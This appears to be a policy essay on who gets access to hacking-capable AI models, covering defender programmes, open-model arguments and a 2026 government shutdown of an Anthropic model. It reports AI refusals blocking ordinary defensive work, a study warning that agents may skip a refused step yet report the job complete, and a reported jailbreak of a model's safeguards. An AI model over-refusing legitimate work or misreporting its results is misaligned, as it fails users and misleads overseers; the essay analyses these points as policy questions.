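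Bianco thinks the penalty used to be worth accepting, because hosted models were far better than open ones. But the newest hosted models have tighter safeguards, and open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. He advises security teams to record how often their models refuse, and either keep a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse at all. He calls this "operational sovereignty", meaning that the defender has the final say over what its AI may do.

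The argument is convincing for the analysis of past attacks. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read Hugging Face's log, so a better model that refused was of no use. The models Campbell and colleagues studied, which date from 2024, refused 18.9% of the student defenders' requests about responding to incidents and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities. A person can reword a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent may skip the refused step and still report the job as complete.

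Attackers do face some burden from access restrictions, so the claim that they face none is too strong. An attacker who wants the newest hosted model has to trick its safeguards or steal or buy an account, and one who settles for an open model gets capabilities that are some months old. A defender who falls back on the same open model has the same capabilities as that attacker, which is roughly what Bianco asks for. But she loses the lead that the restriction was meant to give her, which matters most for finding flaws before anyone has attacked.

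Bianco also writes that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. The failed attempts must have taken some time, but Hugging Face mentions no delay in its disclosure and stresses how fast the analysis was.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists his employer, Cisco, among the launch partners. Large companies evidently find refusals a nuisance too, but they can afford Bianco's remedy, which many small companies can't.

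### Who got in first

Most of the launch partners Anthropic named in April were large technology companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services run cloud services; Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom make hardware; and Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security products. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. All eleven are based in the United States. They made up about a fifth of the first 50 or so members.

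The members added in June were more international. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists fourteen of their countries, taken from a Financial Times report that cited a person familiar with the matter. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. None of the fourteen is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, though the list is incomplete.

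Organisations outside the programme also benefit from it. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital in Nairobi gets the repair too. But a national tax system or a regional bank often runs software written for it alone, and nobody in the programme has a reason to check that software.

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced hacking capabilities and tools. Its Glasswing programme then had about 200 members. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by early September, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). If 200,000 defenders need access, OpenAI had reached about 1% of them and Glasswing 0.1%. Many of the rest had presumably never applied, so the shares were low partly because the programmes were new and partly because they were selective.

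### Competent people without the right papers

Several kinds of defender or scientist can be good at the work and still fail an entry condition:

| Who | What stops them | What they can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Lone researcher or bug hunter | Higher tiers are almost entirely for organisations | The lowest restricted tier |
| Volunteer software maintainer | Little time to apply or to check findings | The lowest tier and free scans |
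| Small testing firm | Needs a recognised credential or two certified testers | The lowest tier |
| Biologist at a university outside the United States | OpenAI's academic plan is for American universities | A paid business agreement |
| Defender without an accepted photo ID | The identity check | Ordinary hosted models and open ones |

Certificates are harder for some testers to afford than others. The course and exam for OSCP, one of the certificates Anthropic accepts, cost well over $1,000 a person. A London firm can recover that from one client, but it is more than two months' pay for a tester who earns $500 a month.

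Identity documents are a smaller obstacle for most people, but the requirement shuts a few out completely. A refugee whose passport has expired may have no document that Anthropic's identity check accepts, even if her work is well known.

Other people would probably qualify but don't want to apply. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account by a senior engineer who asked Claude to look for security problems in his own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to having to wait several days, hand over a passport and give up any exemption from data retention to get permission to protect his own service. He instead used open models hosted in the European Union, including GLM-5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped repair it and checked the repair.

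The process works for some small applicants. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards allowed its author to analyse a computer worm once the company had approved the author's application. The author noted that the only change was in what Anthropic knew about the person asking. Neither of these two individual experiences shows how often people in the same position get through.

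### Whether excluding small defenders endangers everyone

One objection to all this is about fairness: a skilled person shouldn't lose work to a less skilled one who has a better-known employer. That objection stands even if nobody's security suffers. A more ambitious version holds that shutting out small defenders leaves everyone less safe, and it needs five premises:

1. The entry conditions keep out many competent, honest defenders.
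2. Those defenders can't get equally good help elsewhere.
3. Without it, they repair fewer flaws or respond more slowly to attacks.
4. The resulting harm spreads to other people.
5. That harm is greater than the harm the conditions prevent.

The first is plausible, but no one has counted the cases. The second depends on the task. Hugging Face and techtipsy both finished their work with open models, so the restriction delayed and annoyed them more than it harmed their security. Someone trying to find a subtle flaw before attackers do has more to lose from using a model that is several months behind.

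The third premise is weakest for volunteer maintainers, though they might seem the most sympathetic case. They already have thousands of reported flaws to fix, and a model that is better at finding flaws would add to the backlog. A model that tests reports and drafts repairs could reduce it, if maintainers have time to review what it writes.

But maintainers are the best example of the fourth premise. A flaw in one volunteer's image library can end up in thousands of products, including those of companies with large security teams. A break-in at a small water company affects a whole town. A break-in at a dental practice mostly harms the practice and its patients, so the claim that everyone is less safe doesn't fit that case well.

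For the fifth premise, suppose each honest user prevents harm worth $b$ on average, a share $m$ of applicants are malicious, and access lets each malicious user do extra harm worth $L$. When $m$ is small, admitting the group reduces harm overall if

$$b>m\times L$$

If one applicant in 10,000 is malicious and each malicious user does an extra $1.2 million of damage, about what the ransomware attackers took from one victim, the average honest user has to prevent only $120 of harm to offset this. If each malicious user could do $1 billion of damage, the figure rises to $100,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the argument is strong for help with reading logs and repairing code, where $L$ is small, and much weaker for tools that write exploits.

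### What the companies offer small defenders

OpenAI's largest response came in September, when it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships over about six months. The programme started in the United States, with priority for groups such as water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, and OpenAI planned to include partner countries within weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit against OpenAI's own products. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the announcement came on the same day as GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for hacking.

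American public bodies get a further discount. OpenAI waives its usual fee of $15 per user per month for eligible federal, state, local and tribal organisations and halves their usage costs. It also offers Daybreak Blue to those that are verified. Daybreak Red remains at the standard commercial price.

These offers address cost, which is a real obstacle for a small utility, but they don't remove the entry conditions. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying doesn't guarantee funding, model access or a particular timeline. Even with credits, a water company's only administrator may not have time to use them.

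The training may therefore be worth more than the credits. In a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American organisation that shares security information among public bodies, OpenAI is combining Daybreak access with guided training and hands-on help. More than 35 partner products and services also use OpenAI's models, so customers can benefit without learning to direct a hacking model. But the smallest operators may not hear about any of this. The utilities at OpenAI's second gathering, from 40 states and the District of Columbia, together serve more than half of the US population, so many of them must be large.

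Anthropic's much smaller fund is for open-source software. It offers $35 million in credits to organisations that repair flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and repair, or try to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. The fund is starting with a few large pilot grants, so a volunteer who maintains one small library is unlikely to receive one, though she might benefit from the work of an organisation that does.

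Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations, money that can pay for staff as well as computing. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, $4 million would fund about 27 engineers for a year, which is useful but small compared with a backlog of thousands of flaws.

Opening the lowest tier to individuals answers the objection about affiliation more directly. Anthropic names independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters among those who can apply, and the tier now includes recent Mythos models. By the calculation above, this tier is also the right place to be generous. But Anthropic added Mythos models to the programme only in October, after GLM-5.3 was available to download. Individuals who had been waiting for Mythos since April therefore got none of the head start over open models that the invited companies had.

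Free scans help maintainers without requiring them to meet almost any of the conditions for using a dangerous model. The scans do little to relieve the shortage of time, because somebody still has to sort real flaws from mistaken reports. Small companies with private code have fewer options from Anthropic. When its Claude Security scans with Mythos launched in August, they were for customers on Enterprise plans, who pay for the usage.

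Hardly any of this helps a skilled person who lacks accepted identity documents and doesn't belong to an organisation. Suppliers could let established open-source projects vouch for contributors whose work they have reviewed for years. The Linux Foundation, already a Glasswing partner, would be an obvious place to try this. Maintainers can judge whether a contributor's fixes are careful without seeing her passport, but that wouldn't let investigators trace her if she misused the access. This sponsorship would suit defensive work better than exploit development, and it would still exclude talented newcomers whom no project knows.

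## Openness and who decides

Fairer entry conditions would admit more of the defenders now shut out, but somebody would still decide who gets in. Supporters of open models would rather let everyone have a capability, including people who will misuse it, than let any company or government make that decision.

### Howard's case against gatekeepers

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, compares a general AI model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. Howard concludes that the only way to guarantee nobody misuses a model is to keep people from accessing it directly and offer them a narrow, supervised service instead.

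Howard thinks restricting access to the full model creates a worse danger. People with the full model can retrain it, study how it works inside and use it to build better models, while customers of the service can't. If AI becomes extremely powerful, so does whoever holds the full model. Anyone who wants to compete will then try to train their own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million, or steal one through bribery or blackmail. Others will seek jobs in the companies and government departments that control access. The restriction would therefore keep the model from the honest majority but not from people who are rich or ruthless. Howard would rather rely on that majority, and compares this to the Enlightenment idea of trusting everyone with education and the vote.

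Howard opposed a proposal to license developers, but he isn't against all regulation. He would hold people liable for the harm they do with AI, regulate high-risk uses and secure the points where harm happens, such as machines that print DNA. He would also require organisations to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and require safety checks before some of those connections. A rule that only trained staff may run an AI agent on a hospital's network would fit with these measures, but his argument counts against making people qualify before they can have the model at all.

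The weakest step in Howard's argument is the demand for a guarantee. No driving licence guarantees that its holder won't kill someone, and a check that prevented half of all misuse would still be useful. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative general AI by 2043. By late 2026, models could break into a defended company network without help, so waiting is riskier than it looked.

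The same progress makes the power gap Howard describes more plausible. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations outside Anthropic had access to Claude Mythos Preview. An open model nearly matched it within five months, but only because a Chinese company published that model's weights, which is roughly the remedy he recommends.

### Research, competition and the right to compute

Restricting models also makes it harder for outsiders to check them. Howard quotes researchers at Stanford and Princeton who warn that vulnerabilities in a closed model might cause harm before anyone independent finds them. A developer can give some researchers deeper access, but it then decides who checks its model.

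Restrictions can affect competition too. Anthropic lets approved companies build defensive products on its restricted models if their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. This makes sense for safety, because such products would give access to people Anthropic hasn't checked. But Anthropic also sells its own security scanner, so it sets the rules for some of its competitors.

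Some American lawmakers want to protect access to computing by law. Montana passed the first Right to Compute Act in 2025, and lawmakers in other states, including New Hampshire, have proposed their own versions. Under Montana's act, any state or local government restriction on the lawful private use of computing resources must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

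The Act would probably protect a Montanan who runs an open-weight model at home from a state licensing rule, unless the state could show a compelling need for the rule. It gives her no right to use a hosted model, because it limits governments and not companies. It also can't block a federal restriction, since federal law overrides state law.

### Harms that nobody can undo

The best reply to Howard is that a developer can't take back a model it has published, even if the danger turns out to be large. Keeping the model hosted leaves the developer free to publish it later if the danger proves small. When the possible harm is an epidemic, this is a strong reason to wait, even if the epidemic is unlikely. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that governments can still reduce the risk after developers lose control of the weights,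 but only by acting at the right chokepoints.

Howard replies that regulation can be permanent too. He cites a comparison with leaded petrol, a bad solution that survived for decades because some people profited from it. A licensing body might be as hard to abolish, and the history of banking rules suggests that checks tend to grow. Still, an epidemic could kill millions within months, whereas concentrated power usually builds up slowly enough for people to resist it. Howard fears that AI would eventually take away their means of resisting.

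The two arguments apply to different capabilities:

| Capability | Case for openness | Case that the harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, explaining, ordinary programming | Strong | Weak |
| Reading attack logs, repairing one's own code | Strong, because defenders need it urgently | Weak |
| Writing exploits | Mixed, because attackers gain too | Moderate: companies can repair software, but not every consequence of an attack |
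| Designing dangerous pathogens | Weak, because few people need it | Strong |
| Full weights of the newest general model | Strong, because of the power gap | Strong, because the weights may include everything above |

The argument about general-purpose tools hardly applies to a model built from new laboratory data on dangerous viruses, because such a model is closer to a specialised instrument than to a pen. Restricting it would take little power away from ordinary people.

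The main conflict is over publishing the weights of the best general models, because this releases their useful and dangerous abilities together. A developer could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data and publish the trained model's weights. This would give each side much of what it wants, as long as the omitted data stay restricted.

### Developers, professional bodies and governments

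Developers currently set the conditions for access to restricted capabilities. They are well placed to do this because they know what their models can do, see how people use them, and can suspend an account within minutes. But they answer to hardly anyone for these decisions. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a security worker's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, so Anthropic alone judges whether the user has complied.

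Developers also have commercial reasons to admit large customers and avoid trouble. Howard quotes the technology policy expert Marietje Schaake, who asks readers to imagine the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that banks should write their own rules on money laundering because finance is too complicated for lawmakers.

A professional body would know more about the work than an AI company would. Experienced penetration testers, for example, are probably better than the company's staff at judging whether another tester works safely. A tester could also use one qualification with every supplier, and the body could discipline its members. But members gain from keeping newcomers out, and the record of licensed trades suggests that prices would rise. Many users also belong to no profession, including volunteers who maintain free software, so they have no equivalent of a medical council to assess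 them.

Only a government can bind every supplier and give a rejected applicant the right to go to court. But it can also deny its critics access, and Mill thought the power to prevent crime was especially easy for governments to abuse. Howard thinks a board that licensed the most advanced models could become the most powerful group in the world. In June 2026 the American government showed how it might use such power without a board or licensing statute.

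### June 2026

In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump asked agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called the administration. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

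Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using both models, whether they lived abroad or in the United States. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company shared the participants' names with the government, and objects to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report that officials would approve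 customers case by case, on unclear criteria.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, Axios reported a week later that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release.

Competence played no visible part in these decisions. The directive would have kept Fable 5 from a Canadian working in Boston who had spent twenty years testing hospital networks, but not from an American who had never written code. It also barred some of the people who had built the model. Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners had passed the same selection process as the American ones, but when some of the Americans regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over the rest.

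If Anthropic had held every user's passport details, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans that night. Fewer people would have lost access, but it would have become easy to exclude people by nationality.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The White House adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could strengthen its own defences first.

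*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Semafor report that suggests another possible reason: officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it.

These reasons deserve some weight. If officials really believed that attackers were using a dangerous capability, acting before they had all the evidence was defensible, especially since Anthropic could switch a hosted model back on.

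But the public evidence is thin. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but outside experts who saw Amazon's findings agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, found no risk beyond those other public models already pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

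Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed it. The signatories wanted regulators to consult industry and academia, make policy through a democratic process and give companies time to fix problems, according to Defense One (2026).

Honest users were still affected after the models came back. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but conceded that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

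Critics disagree with the White House about whether its role in releasing AI models amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system licensing that is voluntary "in name only". From the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. In July, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve releases.

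The government required permission in June, as a licensing authority would, but nobody outside the government knew the conditions. An applicant therefore knew less about the requirements than a learner driver does. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests of what models can do, but does not cover who should use them. The government still hadn't published the framework in October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

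### What fair procedure would need

A fair procedure needs at least four things, whoever runs it:

- **Published criteria** let people see what they must show, and make it harder to invent a new condition for someone unwelcome.
- **Reasons for refusal** let an honest applicant correct a mistake, such as a misspelt company name.
- **An appeal** puts the case before someone who didn't make the first decision.
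- **An outside audit** can find patterns that no single applicant would see, such as a supplier that rejects most small firms or most applicants from one country.

| | Published criteria | Reasons for refusal | Appeal | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Yes, most detailed for red teams | Not promised | Only a new application after seven days | None apparent |
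| OpenAI's Daybreak | Partly | General causes of failed identity checks | None apparent | None apparent |
| June directive on Anthropic's models | No | No specific details in the letter | None apparent, though Anthropic negotiated | None apparent |
| GPT-5.6 preview | No | None published | None apparent | None apparent |

Anthropic's programme does best, mainly because a security team can find out in advance what evidence to collect. But reapplying is a poor substitute for an appeal, since the same company decides again and the applicant may not know what to change. At the highest tier, the US government joins the review, but its second opinion is not independent.

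The June directive did badly partly because of the law behind it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China. The Act also exempts these decisions from most of the court review that ordinarily applies to government agencies.

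Security sometimes justifies secrecy, because telling a suspected attacker exactly which requests gave him away would help him avoid detection next time. The supplier could give him only a general reason and show the full file to an independent reviewer. It could also suspend someone at once and explain afterwards, as long as it had to restore access or defend the decision by a fixed deadline.

American law has a precedent for such deadlines. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film banned and prove its case there. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks any system for licensing weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Refusing someone a hacking tool is less like censorship than banning a publication,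 but requiring the authority to decide quickly and prove its case would be useful there too.

Appeals needn't take much staff time. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, the supplier wrongly refused about 5,000. If one in ten of them appealed and each case took two hours, the appeals would take about 1,000 hours, a little over half a year's work for one person.

Dividing the work would also help. A legislature could set the criteria and create the right of appeal, and professional bodies could assess skill for the few tasks that require it. Developers would still check documents, monitor use and suspend accounts. Because a law is slower to change than a company's help page, it should set principles and leave the list of accepted certificates to someone who can update it within weeks.

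### Whether the federal bills cover users

In early December 2026, three major proposals on advanced AI were before Congress, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

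All three cover developers and their models. As Transformer describes them, none would test, register or license the people who use a model, or give a rejected user a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee disclosure and court review whenever a president restricts a model. That would have helped Anthropic in June, but it wouldn't help a bug hunter whom Anthropic turned down, because a private company made that decision.

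The bills could still affect users indirectly. A regulator that can refuse a release can offer to allow it only for approved customers, as officials did with GPT-5.6. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. A developer facing that risk might reasonably ask customers for more evidence of competence, or decide that small and unfamiliar customers aren't worth the trouble.
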